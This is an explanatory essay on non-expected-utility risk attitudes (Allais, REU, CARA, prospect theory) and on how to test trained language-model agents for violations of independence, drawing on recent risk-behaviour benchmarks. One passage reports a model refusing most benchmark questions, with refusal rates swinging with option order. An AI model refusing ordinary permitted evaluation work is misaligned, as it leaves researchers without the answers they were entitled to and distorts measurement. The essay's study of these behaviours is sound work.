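# Whether to correct non-expected-utility risk attitudes in trained AI agents

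## What it means for an agent to depart from expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, and takes the option with the highest total. People often break this rule, and economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether doing so is a mistake.

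Developers of AI agents face a version of the same question. An AI agent is a system that carries out complex tasks with little supervision, such as planning a trip or managing a budget. It often has to choose among options whose results are uncertain, and Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask what attitude to risk should guide those choices. In their opening example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have an even chance of a table at the first and are certain of one at the second. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. If an assistant knew only how much they valued each dinner and how likely they thought they were to get a table, it could not tell them apart.

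Suppose a developer finds that a trained agent chooses among gambles in a way that no expected-utility maximiser would. The developer can leave the agent's risk attitude alone, train the agent to maximise expected utility, or make it risk-neutral about money and other goods. An agent that maximises expected utility can still be cautious about these goods, while a risk-neutral agent always takes the option with the highest expected amount of money, computing time or whatever else is at stake. It is easy to confuse the last two options, mostly because writers use "risk-averse" and "risk-neutral" in more than one sense.

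### Lotteries, utilities and the axioms

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is a lottery, and so, trivially, is a sure $40. A utility function u gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. If a lottery L yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

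The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. An agent whose utility is linear in dollars has a certainty equivalent of $50 for the coin flip. If an agent prefers $40 to the flip, its certainty equivalent is below $40.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that one can work backwards, from an agent's preferences among lotteries to its utilities, so long as the preferences satisfy certain axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

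- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

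An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Philosophers disagree about what utilities measure. Some think they measure something real, such as strength of desire, while others treat them only as a summary of an agent's choices. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to be cautious about resources, takes the second view. On that reading, if an eleventh dollar adds more utility than a thousand-and-first, that means only that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. It doesn't imply anything about how hard the agent would work for either dollar.

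Independence is the most important axiom here. To see the idea behind it, suppose an agent prefers A to B, then learns that a coin will be tossed first. On heads, the agent gets C whatever it chose, and on tails, it gets whichever of A or B it chose. Since the heads branch is the same either way, it seems that the agent can ignore it and still prefer A.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices that many people find natural but that break this rule. The conflict is clearest when the lotteries are spread over a hundred tickets, much as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* does.

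| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer D to C. A and B differ only on the last eleven tickets, where A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. The first 89 tickets pay the same within each pair, so independence requires the agent to ignore them. Choosing A over B requires that 0.11u($1 million) exceed 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u($0). Choosing D over C requires the reverse, so no utilities for the three amounts are consistent with both choices.

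### Two sources of caution

An agent can be cautious and still maximize expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other could drink several and enjoy each as much as the last, but she wants a guaranteed minimum and would give it up only for a very valuable upside. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, but for different reasons. The first drinker gets little from another cup, while the second objects to how the flip spreads out her possible results.

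Expected utility theory represents the first drinker with a utility curve that flattens after one cup. Economists say that coffee has diminishing marginal utility for her. An expected-utility maximiser is risk-averse about a good, meaning she prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average, exactly when her utility curve for that good flattens in this way. The theory has no separate way to represent the second drinker's attitude, which the literature calls global sensitivity. Flattening her curve too would misdescribe her if utility measures how much she enjoys each cup. A person with her attitude will also have some preferences, such as the Allais preferences, that no curve can reproduce.

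Explaining risk aversion entirely by the curvature of the utility function raises a further difficulty. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that, for an expected-utility maximiser, caution about modest gambles implies absurd caution about large ones. If such an agent would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

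### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule that gives the second coffee drinker's attitude a place of its own. It is formally the same as the "anticipated utility" that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, as Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, observes, but Quiggin meant to describe choices and Buchak means to say which choices are rational. (Whether she succeeds is a separate matter from how the rule works.) Order the outcomes of a lottery from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, is

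REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least it can get. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the outcome just below, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. When r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. When r is convex, as with r(p) = p², the agent gives improvements it will probably miss less weight than their probability. Buchak calls such an agent risk-avoidant.

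Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, considers a choice between a stable job, with utility 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of ending in utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser narrowly prefers it. With the risk function r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8²(3) + 0.3²(2) + 0.01²(1), or about 3.10, so the agent prefers the stable job. A concave risk function instead raises the start-up's value, to 4.88 when r(p) is the square root of p.

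One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. Easwaran explains that an REU agent never prefers a dominated lottery so long as r is strictly increasing, because every outcome then carries some positive weight.

### The $40 and the $100

We can compare agents using a simpler choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing, which Forethought uses to illustrate risk aversion. An REU agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to the number of dollars takes the $40. The flip guarantees $0 and adds $100 with probability one half, so the agent values it at 0.5² × 100 = 25.

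Now the agent must choose between a 75% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, and an even chance of $100 or $40. It values the first gamble at 0.75² × 100 = 56.25. The second guarantees $40 and adds $60 with probability one half, so the agent values it at 40 + 0.5² × 60 = 55. The agent therefore takes the first gamble and gives up the guaranteed $40.

No expected-utility maximiser makes both choices, whatever the shape of its utility curve between $0 and $100. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and let x be the utility of $40. Taking the sure $40 over the flip requires x > 0.5. Taking the 75% chance requires 0.75 > 0.5 + 0.5x, which means x < 0.5.

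This directly violates independence. An equal mix of a sure $40 and a sure $100 gives the even chance of $100 or $40. An equal mix of the coin flip and a sure $100 gives the 75% chance of $100. The agent reversed its preference because both options were mixed with the same sure $100.

The preference reverses because REU weights outcomes by rank. Choosing the flip over the sure $40 means gaining $60 in the winning half of cases and giving up $40 in the losing half. With r(p) = p², the better half gets a weight of 0.25 and the worse half 0.75, so the gain is worth 15 and the loss 30. After the mixing, the shared $100 occupies the better half of the ranking, and the same gain and loss fall in the two lower quarters, where the weights are closer together, at 0.3125 and 0.4375. The gain is now worth 18.75 and the loss 17.50, so the agent prefers the flip.

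This agent does not make the Allais choices if its utility is linear in dollars. It then values lottery B at $1,020,100, slightly more than the sure million, because $5 million is worth five times as much to it as $1 million. If $5 million were worth only twice as much, the agent would show both Allais preferences. An agent that violates independence in some choices can therefore still choose as expected utility theory allows in others.

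Compare an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which Forethought recommends as a training target on safety grounds. It maximises expected utility, with utility over wealth w given by

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw).

α sets how quickly the curve flattens. Adding a fixed sum to the agent's wealth shrinks differences in utility by the same factor, so the agent's aversion to a given gamble does not depend on how rich it is. With α = 0.01 and w in dollars, $40 has a utility of about 0.330 and the coin flip has an expected utility of about 0.316, so the CARA agent takes the $40, as the REU agent did. In the second choice, however, the CARA agent values the 75% chance of $100 at 0.474 and the even chance of $100 or $40 at 0.481, so it chooses the option that includes the $40.

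The two kinds of caution also behave differently as the stakes change. If the prize shrinks to $1, the CARA agent values the coin flip at 49.9 cents, which is almost risk-neutral, while the REU agent still values it at 25 cents. With larger stakes, the CARA agent refuses an even chance of losing $70 no matter how large the possible gain, which is the kind of result that Rabin's theorem describes. The REU agent accepts any coin flip in which the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss, a rule that seems reasonable for large sums but too cautious for pennies.

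### What "make it risk-neutral" could mean

The developer's options correspond to different rows of answers to the same two questions.

| Agent | Sure $40, or a coin flip for $100? | 75% chance of $100, or an even chance of $100 or $40? | Maximises expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REU, r(p) = p², utility linear in dollars | Sure $40 (40 against 25) | 75% chance (56.25 against 55) | No |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | Sure $40 (0.330 against 0.316) | Even chance (0.481 against 0.474) | Yes |
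| Risk-neutral about dollars | Coin flip (50 against 40) | 75% chance (75 against 70) | Yes |

Suppose someone tells the developer to make the first agent risk-neutral. If that means the agent should maximise expected utility, the CARA agent is an acceptable result, and it differs from the original only in the second choice. If it means the agent should maximise expected dollars, the original agent's second choice was fine, and the developer has to change the first choice instead.

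Both usages appear in the literature. Clatterbuck and colleagues write that expected utility maximisation requires "strict risk neutrality", though they grant in a footnote that one can build risk aversion into the utilities. Forethought calls an agent that maximises expected utility risk-averse in resources. The CARA agent is risk-neutral in the first usage and risk-averse in the second, but both describe the same behaviour.

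Some of the confusion comes from a dispute over what utility measures. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the example of a patient who values each remaining year of life equally and must choose between losing two years for certain and a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average. If utility measures only how much the patient values the outcomes, expected utility theory requires the gamble, and it seems right to call the theory risk-neutral about value. If utility can also reflect the patient's attitude to risk, the theory permits accepting the certain loss, and "risk-neutral" is the wrong name for the theory.

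The distinction matters to the developer. Suppose the REU agent's linear utility function describes what it wants, so that it cares about every dollar equally. Replacing r(p) = p² with r(p) = p then turns it into a maximiser of expected dollars. To get an expected-utility maximiser that still prefers the sure $40, the developer would have to make it care less about additional dollars, which changes its goals and not only how it pursues them. On the view that utility only summarises choices, there is no further fact about what the agent wants, and the developer is simply replacing one pattern of choice with another. On either view, "risk-neutral about dollars" or "expected-utility maximiser" is safer than "risk-neutral" alone.

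### Other descriptions of the same choices

An expected-utility theorist might object that these examples under-describe the outcomes. Perhaps ending up with nothing is worse after passing up a sure million, because of the regret. If the description includes that regret, the Allais choices no longer conflict with the theory. This reply is harder to make for the choices involving $40 and $100. An agent that takes the 75% chance and loses has passed up a guaranteed $40, and so has an agent that takes the flip and loses. If the regret is equally bad in both cases, the contradiction returns, because the two choices require x to be both above and below 0.5 − 0.5d, where d is the extra loss of utility from regret. To avoid this, the theorist would have to say that the agent values complete certainty about the amount, so that a $40 it was sure of is a better outcome than a $40 it happened to get.

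That is coherent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics worry the axioms no longer rule anything out if we have enough freedom to redescribe outcomes. A developer who claims that an agent departs from expected utility therefore has to assume some description of the outcomes. Here the description is the number of dollars the agent ends up with.

REU is only one of several models of departures from expected utility. The best known is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues stress two findings behind it. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and they care much more about avoiding losses than about making gains. The value of a lottery is the sum of w(p)v(x) over its outcomes, where v is steeper for losses than for gains and w turns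 each probability into a weight that may differ from it. The choice of reference point can reverse a preference. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman offered two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, one with a certain result and one a gamble. 72% of respondents preferred the certain result when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Similarly, an agent that follows prospect theory might take $40 over the coin flip, but if it were given $100 first, it might flip a coin for the whole sum rather than give back $60. The REU agent would give back the $60 and keep $40, because its utility depends on the final amount.

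Weighted-linear utility, which Bottomley and Williamson defended in 2023 as a rival to REU, attaches the extra weight to outcomes. The value of a lottery is the sum of p·w(x)·u(x) divided by the sum of p·w(x), with smaller weights w for better outcomes. If an agent following this rule is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. The REU agent, by contrast, finds $25 exactly as good as the flip for $100 but values a coin toss between those two at only $18.75. Weighted-linear utility can still reproduce both of the REU agent's choices in the running example. With utility linear in dollars and weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.6 for $0, $40 and $100, the flip is worth 37.50 against a sure 40, and the 75% chance is worth 64.29 against 64 for its alternative. So an agent that makes both choices violates independence, but we can't tell from the choices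 alone which of these rules, if any, it follows.

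## Finding out whether a trained agent really departs from it

Two answers, one about a sure $40 and one about a 75% chance of $100, are enough to show that an idealised agent violates expected utility theory. A language model's answers are harder to interpret, because they may change when someone repeats the question, swaps the order of the options or alters a word, and the model may turn down a gamble for reasons unrelated to risk. To find out whether a trained agent departs from the theory, a developer has to measure how cautious it is, give it pairs of choices that test the independence axiom, repeat and reword them, and see which decision rule best predicts the answers. Researchers have measured caution in many models but have rarely given them the paired choices.

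### Measuring a certainty equivalent

The usual way to measure caution is to offer a gamble against a series of sure amounts and find the amount at which the agent switches from the gamble to the sure amount. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) applied this method, borrowed from experiments on people, to nine language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and four Chinese developers. In the basic version, the model chooses between a sure number of tokens, a play currency with no use outside the game, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each choice 50 times.

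Most of the leading models switch abruptly from one option to the other, but a few give mixed answers over a range of sure amounts. The researchers fit a curve to the answers in both cases. If s is the sure amount, the curve gives the probability of taking it as

Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁s))).

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which this probability is one half, or −β₀/β₁. A risk-neutral model should be indifferent at 10 tokens. If it takes the gamble at 9 and breaks the tie at 10 by taking the sure amount, the curve crosses one half at about 9.5. An estimate of 9.5 in this experiment therefore indicates risk neutrality rather than slight caution.

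### Why single coin flips are not enough

All the gambles in this benchmark have even odds. Suppose a tester finds that an agent values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at $25. The agent might follow risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, as in the running example. But it might instead be an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of its dollars. The flip's expected utility would then be 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is also the utility of $25. Changing the prize doesn't help the tester tell these apart, since both kinds of agent value an even chance of $X or nothing at a quarter of $X.

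A coin flip involves only one probability. A low r(0.5) and a flattening utility curve both lower the certainty equivalent, so we can't tell from that number alone which one lowered it. Mikaelson and colleagues say that they did not try to separate the two, and that tests at even odds may not reveal how models treat other probabilities.

A tester can use coin flips to show that an agent departs from expected utility by making the agent's valuations of earlier flips the prizes in a later one. Suppose the agent values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25. The tester then measures its certainty equivalents for an even chance of $25 or $100 and for an even chance of $0 or $25. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, an expected-utility maximiser must give these two amounts utilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A flip between them has a utility of 0.5, the same as $25, so the agent must value it at $25. The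 square-root agent's two amounts are $56.25 and $6.25, and it values a flip between them at $25. The REU agent's amounts are $43.75 and $6.25, but it values a flip between them at only $15.63. The test needs four measurements, and an error in an early one carries over into the last.

The choices about $40 and $100 give a shorter test if we replace the $40 with a variable amount, $s. In the plain choice, the agent compares a sure $s with a coin flip for $100. In the mixed choice, it compares an even chance of $100 or $s with a 75% chance of $100. By the same algebra as for $40, an expected-utility maximiser takes the option that includes $s when u(s) > 0.5, so it must switch at the same amount in both choices, whatever the shape of its utility curve. An REU agent with utility linear in dollars switches at 100r(0.5) in the plain choice and at 100[r(0.75) − r(0.5)]/[1 − r(0.5)] in the mixed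 one.

| Agent | Switching amount, plain choice | Switching amount, mixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral about dollars | $50 | $50 |
| Maximises expected square root of dollars | $25 | $25 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $37.99 | $37.99 |
| REU, r(p) = p², utility linear in dollars | $25 | $41.67 |

The REU agent contradicts itself only when s lies between $25 and $41.67, so a tester who asked only about $45 would have found no contradiction. Measuring both switching amounts avoids this problem and gives the size of the departure in dollars, here $16.67, which the tester can compare with the measurement error.

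Equal switching amounts do not prove that an agent maximises expected utility, because an REU agent with r(0.5) = 0.25 and r(0.75) = 0.4375 would also switch at $25 in both choices. The tester needs to repeat the exercise at several probabilities, including small ones. Mikaelson and colleagues note that small chances of an extreme gain or a disaster, which their coin flips do not cover, may matter most for safety.

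### Separating a preference from noise

Random error can look like a violation of independence. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser sometimes picks the wrong option, and does so more often when the options are close in utility. The options differ by u(s) − 0.5 in the plain choice and by half as much in the mixed choice. If the agent takes the sure $40 in 73% of plain trials, the standard logistic model of error implies that it takes the option containing the $40 in only 62% of mixed trials. If these answers are paired at random, 28% of the pairs show the REU agent's pattern and 17% show the opposite one. Someone who only counted reversals would report a systematic violation by an agent that has none. Switching amounts avoid this problem, because the value of s at which the agent is equally likely to choose either option is the same in both choices.

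A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, then draws one at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that for a one-letter answer, this procedure is mathematically identical to the standard logistic model of noisy choice in economics, so the logistic form need not be assumed in that case. A developer with access to the scores can therefore read off which option the language model favours and by how much, without drawing samples. This is less useful when the language model reasons at length before answering, because randomness then enters at every step of the reasoning.

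Some errors are systematic. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of identical portfolios, labelled A and B. An unbiased model should choose each label half the time, but seven of the twelve chose one label almost every time. The researchers therefore asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for a label cancels out. They found that the bias mattered mainly when the options were nearly equal in value, which is where a tester looks for a switching amount.

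Mikaelson and colleagues tested stability more broadly. They rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, including as legal prose and in the style of a detective film, and also tried 31 versions that each added a different sentence, such as a remark that it was Tuesday. They report the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent over repeated trials and the largest shift between versions of the question. A larger value of either means a less stable model.

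On these measures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was by far the least stable of four recent models. Its standard deviation was 0.312 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. Putting all the sure amounts in one prompt instead of asking about each separately moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the options moved it by 0.95. Neither change moved the certainty equivalents of the other three models. The paper describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the rest, but its figures show the opposite.

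These spreads roughly indicate how large a departure from independence a test could detect. A shift of 1.46 tokens on a 20-token gamble corresponds to about $7 on a $100 gamble. The REU agent's gap of $16.67 would be noticeable even against a shift of that size, but a gap of $5 would not.

A shift in the certainty equivalent counts as instability only when the change in wording leaves the outcomes the same. Some of the 31 added sentences change what the tokens are worth, by telling the model that the tokens convert into computing credits or that this is the round that counts. An agent with perfectly stable preferences might respond to these sentences.

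Refusals are another problem. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. In one task about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. If a tester had dropped the refusals and fitted a curve to the remaining answers, the result would have depended heavily on the order of the options.

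### Fitting rival models

Once the answers are reasonably stable, the tester can look for a rule that predicts them. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) generated pairs of lotteries with random amounts and probabilities, recorded the choices of six small open models, and fitted a wide range of utility functions. They then tested each model's best-fitting function on lotteries they had held back. The function predicted 94% of choices for an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 60% for a reasoning model, where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues warn that earlier researchers often interpreted a fitted curve without checking the fit.

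A poor fit could mean that the model's answers are noisy, or that it follows a rule nobody has tried. Repeating the questions helps distinguish these. Suppose a model picks its preferred option 60% of the time on every question. No rule could predict more than 60% of its answers, and two answers to the same question would agree only 52% of the time. If a model's repeated answers instead agree 95% of the time and the best curve still predicts only 60% of its choices, the curve is missing a systematic pattern. That pattern need not violate independence. Wang and colleagues weight utilities by the stated probabilities in their setup, and they do not fit REU as an alternative.

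Buchanan and Foster also assume expected utility from the start. They describe each portfolio by its average return μ and its standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and take its value to be

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A positive β means risk aversion. The estimates for all twelve models were positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. This shows that the models are cautious when they choose among such portfolios, but it cannot show whether the caution comes from a curved utility function or from probability weighting, because the prompts contain no probabilities to weight.

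One small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, appears in both the portfolio study and the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues. In the benchmark, it stays within 4% of risk neutrality on coin flips for dollars. In the portfolio study, its fitted β implies that it values an average return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% the same as a sure return of about 7%. The two findings may be compatible, because the portfolio's returns vary much more relative to their average than the coin flips' payoffs do. But someone who read only one of the studies would probably describe the model wrongly.

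To decide between expected utility and its rivals, a tester should fit expected utility with a flexible utility curve, along with REU, prospect theory and weighted-linear utility, and compare them on held-back lotteries where their predictions differ. The square-root agent and the REU agent would make the same choices on coin flips between nothing and a prize, so collecting more of those choices would not help tell them apart.

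### Caution with another explanation

Suppose an agent needs $40 to finish its task and has no use for more. It takes the sure $40 over the coin flip, which looks like strong risk aversion. In the mixed choice, it takes the even chance of $100 or $40, because either amount is enough. Both choices maximise expected utility, so such an agent passes the test for independence even though it would fail a test for risk neutrality about money.

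Real models may have less obvious targets. In one scenario from the benchmark, an AI system could accept rules that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on rules that would allow either 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Claude Opus 5 chose the 14 and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If so, its choice is weak evidence about its attitude to risk, because it was not trying to make more decisions without review. In a pension scenario, Opus 5 argued that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them, which is ordinary diminishing utility. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, but the stated reasons suggest alternative explanations for the tester to rule out.

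Targets also complicate the evidence for prospect theory. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models scenarios described in terms of either gains or losses. In one, a coach chooses tactics with two minutes left in a championship game. When the game was tied, the models chose the safest tactic 89% of the time. When the team was 15 points behind, they chose the riskiest 86% of the time. This fits prospect theory's claim that people take more risks when facing losses. But a coach who only wants to win also has a reason to gamble when behind, and may well be maximising expected utility. The two versions describe different games, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's experiment described the same disease programmes in two ways.

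Payne's other results are evidence against a general tendency to gamble on losses. In a scenario about changing careers, the models chose the safe option 87% of the time in the version about losses and 42% of the time in the version about gains. A scenario about a business merger showed little difference. When Payne gave two of the models the mathematics without the stories, the effect disappeared. The effect seems to depend on the stories, so a developer who finds it in one setting has no reason to expect it in another.

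Limits on resources can also make an agent look as though it has an unusual attitude to risk. Suppose an agent maximises its expected dollars over a whole task. If it runs out of money the task stops, and otherwise it expects to earn another F dollars later. A sure $40 is then worth 40 + F, and the coin flip for $100 is worth 50 + 0.5F, so the agent takes the sure $40 whenever F is more than $20. If it instead needed $60 to continue, it could even prefer a 30% chance of $100 to a sure $40, because only the gamble might keep the task going. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Daniel Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the threat of early termination can push otherwise rational agents towards either caution or risk-taking. They also point out that the limit may bind the agent but not the person it works for, so that the best choice for one is not the best for the other.

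This kind of agent can even fail the independence test. Suppose the tester asks both questions in the same session and the agent keeps what it wins. On the first question, it takes the sure $40 to avoid running out. It then has $40 and cannot run out on the second question, so it takes the 75% chance of $100, which has the higher average payoff. The agent has made the same two choices as the REU agent, even though it maximizes only its expected total.

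To keep an agent's answer to one question from depending on the others, the tester can ask each question in a fresh session, with the same starting balance and the same stated rule for when the task ends. Experimenters cannot reset people this way, so they often pay subjects for one question chosen at random. But that turns the whole experiment into a lottery, and the method works only if subjects treat each question separately, which is close to the assumption being tested.

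### The move towards expected value

The most detailed recent evidence on how models behave comes from Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark, which ran the 20-token gamble on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is neutrality on this scale. Smaller models changed less steadily. The certainty equivalent of the smallest model was 8.97 tokens in the GPT-4 generation and 7.06 in the GPT-5.4 generation. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of neutrality. The answers also became more stable across the generations.

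The neutrality does not extend to large sums of money. The researchers offered six models coin flips whose two prizes lay 50% below and 50% above the average, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. They measured caution by how far the certainty equivalent fell below the average. This shortfall grew from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from nothing to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to neutral throughout. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so a model maximising dollars only had to compare two numbers.

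An agent that grows more cautious as the stakes rise could still be maximising expected utility, but this pattern rules out some simple descriptions. An REU agent with utility linear in dollars would give up the same percentage at every scale, and so would an agent that maximised the expected square root of its payoff. A CARA agent's caution grows with the stakes, but far too quickly: if it gave up 15% at $10 million, it would give up under 2% at $1 million and nothing measurable at $10. A utility curve of some other shape could fit the data, perhaps together with a weighting of probabilities. A habit of being careful when the numbers are large could also fit, and coin flips alone can't distinguish these explanations.

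The benchmark also varied whether the tokens would go to the model, to a human whose preferences it had to estimate, or to another AI system. The table gives certainty equivalents for the five models that reliably distinguished between recipients, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
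| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious when choosing for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no reliable difference. The models mostly became more cautious when told that the tokens would determine someone's money, computing power, or how strongly a system was steered towards helpful behaviour. Of 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount.

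A model that is more careful on a person's behalf may simply be predicting that people are cautious, and have no special attitude to risk of its own. That prediction may be wrong. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, sex, education and income of survey respondents in four cities and asked the models to predict each person's choices among lotteries. Both models predicted more risk aversion than the respondents showed. If newer models make the same mistake, some of their extra caution for humans comes from a factual error about what people want, and a developer could correct that error without changing the model's own attitude to risk.

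Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models have become both risk-neutral and stable because they now compute the expected value and act on it. This calculation gives the same answer whatever the question's wording. Early models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

The models' written explanations support the same conclusion, with one qualification. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and had two other language models classify the replies, including 13,538 in which the model passed up the option with the higher expected value. In these cases, most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but then let details of the scenario override it. The change therefore seems to be less in the models' ability to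 calculate than in how much weight they give the result. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

The evidence is suggestive, but the hypothesis cannot be a complete explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol departs from expected value when the sums are large, and Claude Opus 5 departs from it often. A model can also look stable without calculating expected values, because following any fixed rule will have that effect. In scenarios where a low result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, some models chose to avoid that result in every rewording, while their answers to vaguer scenarios varied.

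This makes neutrality in a laboratory test hard for a developer to interpret. The test gives the model the probabilities and amounts it needs to calculate an expected value. An agent managing a budget may have to estimate both, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do. It would be better to build the plain and mixed choices into realistic tasks and check whether the switching amounts stay the same.

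### Which studies test independence

Buchanan and Foster report a test of "independence", but their condition differs from the independence axiom. They test whether adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changes the odds between the original two. Every model fell short. The weakest, Google's Gemma 4, averaged 0.122 on a scale where 1 means no change, a score that corresponds to roughly a fifteenfold shift in the odds. This inconsistency matters for agents that choose from long menus. But the test adds an option to a menu, while the axiom concerns mixing each of two lotteries with a third, so an agent could satisfy either condition and violate the other.

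The same models did better on other tests. They always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both, and they rarely gave circular rankings of three portfolios. Their rankings were fairly stable, though the strength of their preferences was not. Buchanan and Foster used models that answer without extended reasoning and forced them to reply with a single letter, so these results may not hold for agents that think before they act.

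Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, found a more basic inconsistency. They used the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but people will pay only a modest sum to play. With some randomness in the sampling, 26 of the 28 models also named a finite price, with a median of $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure.

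The limited game never pays more than the original, so nobody who prefers more money to less should pay more for it. Yet these numbers imply that at least eleven models did. Neither an expected-utility maximiser nor an REU agent would make that mistake, since both respect stochastic dominance. The models seem to have given the expected value when they could use it and a conventional small number when they could not. Fitting a single risk attitude to both answers would be pointless, because there is no sign that one attitude produced them.

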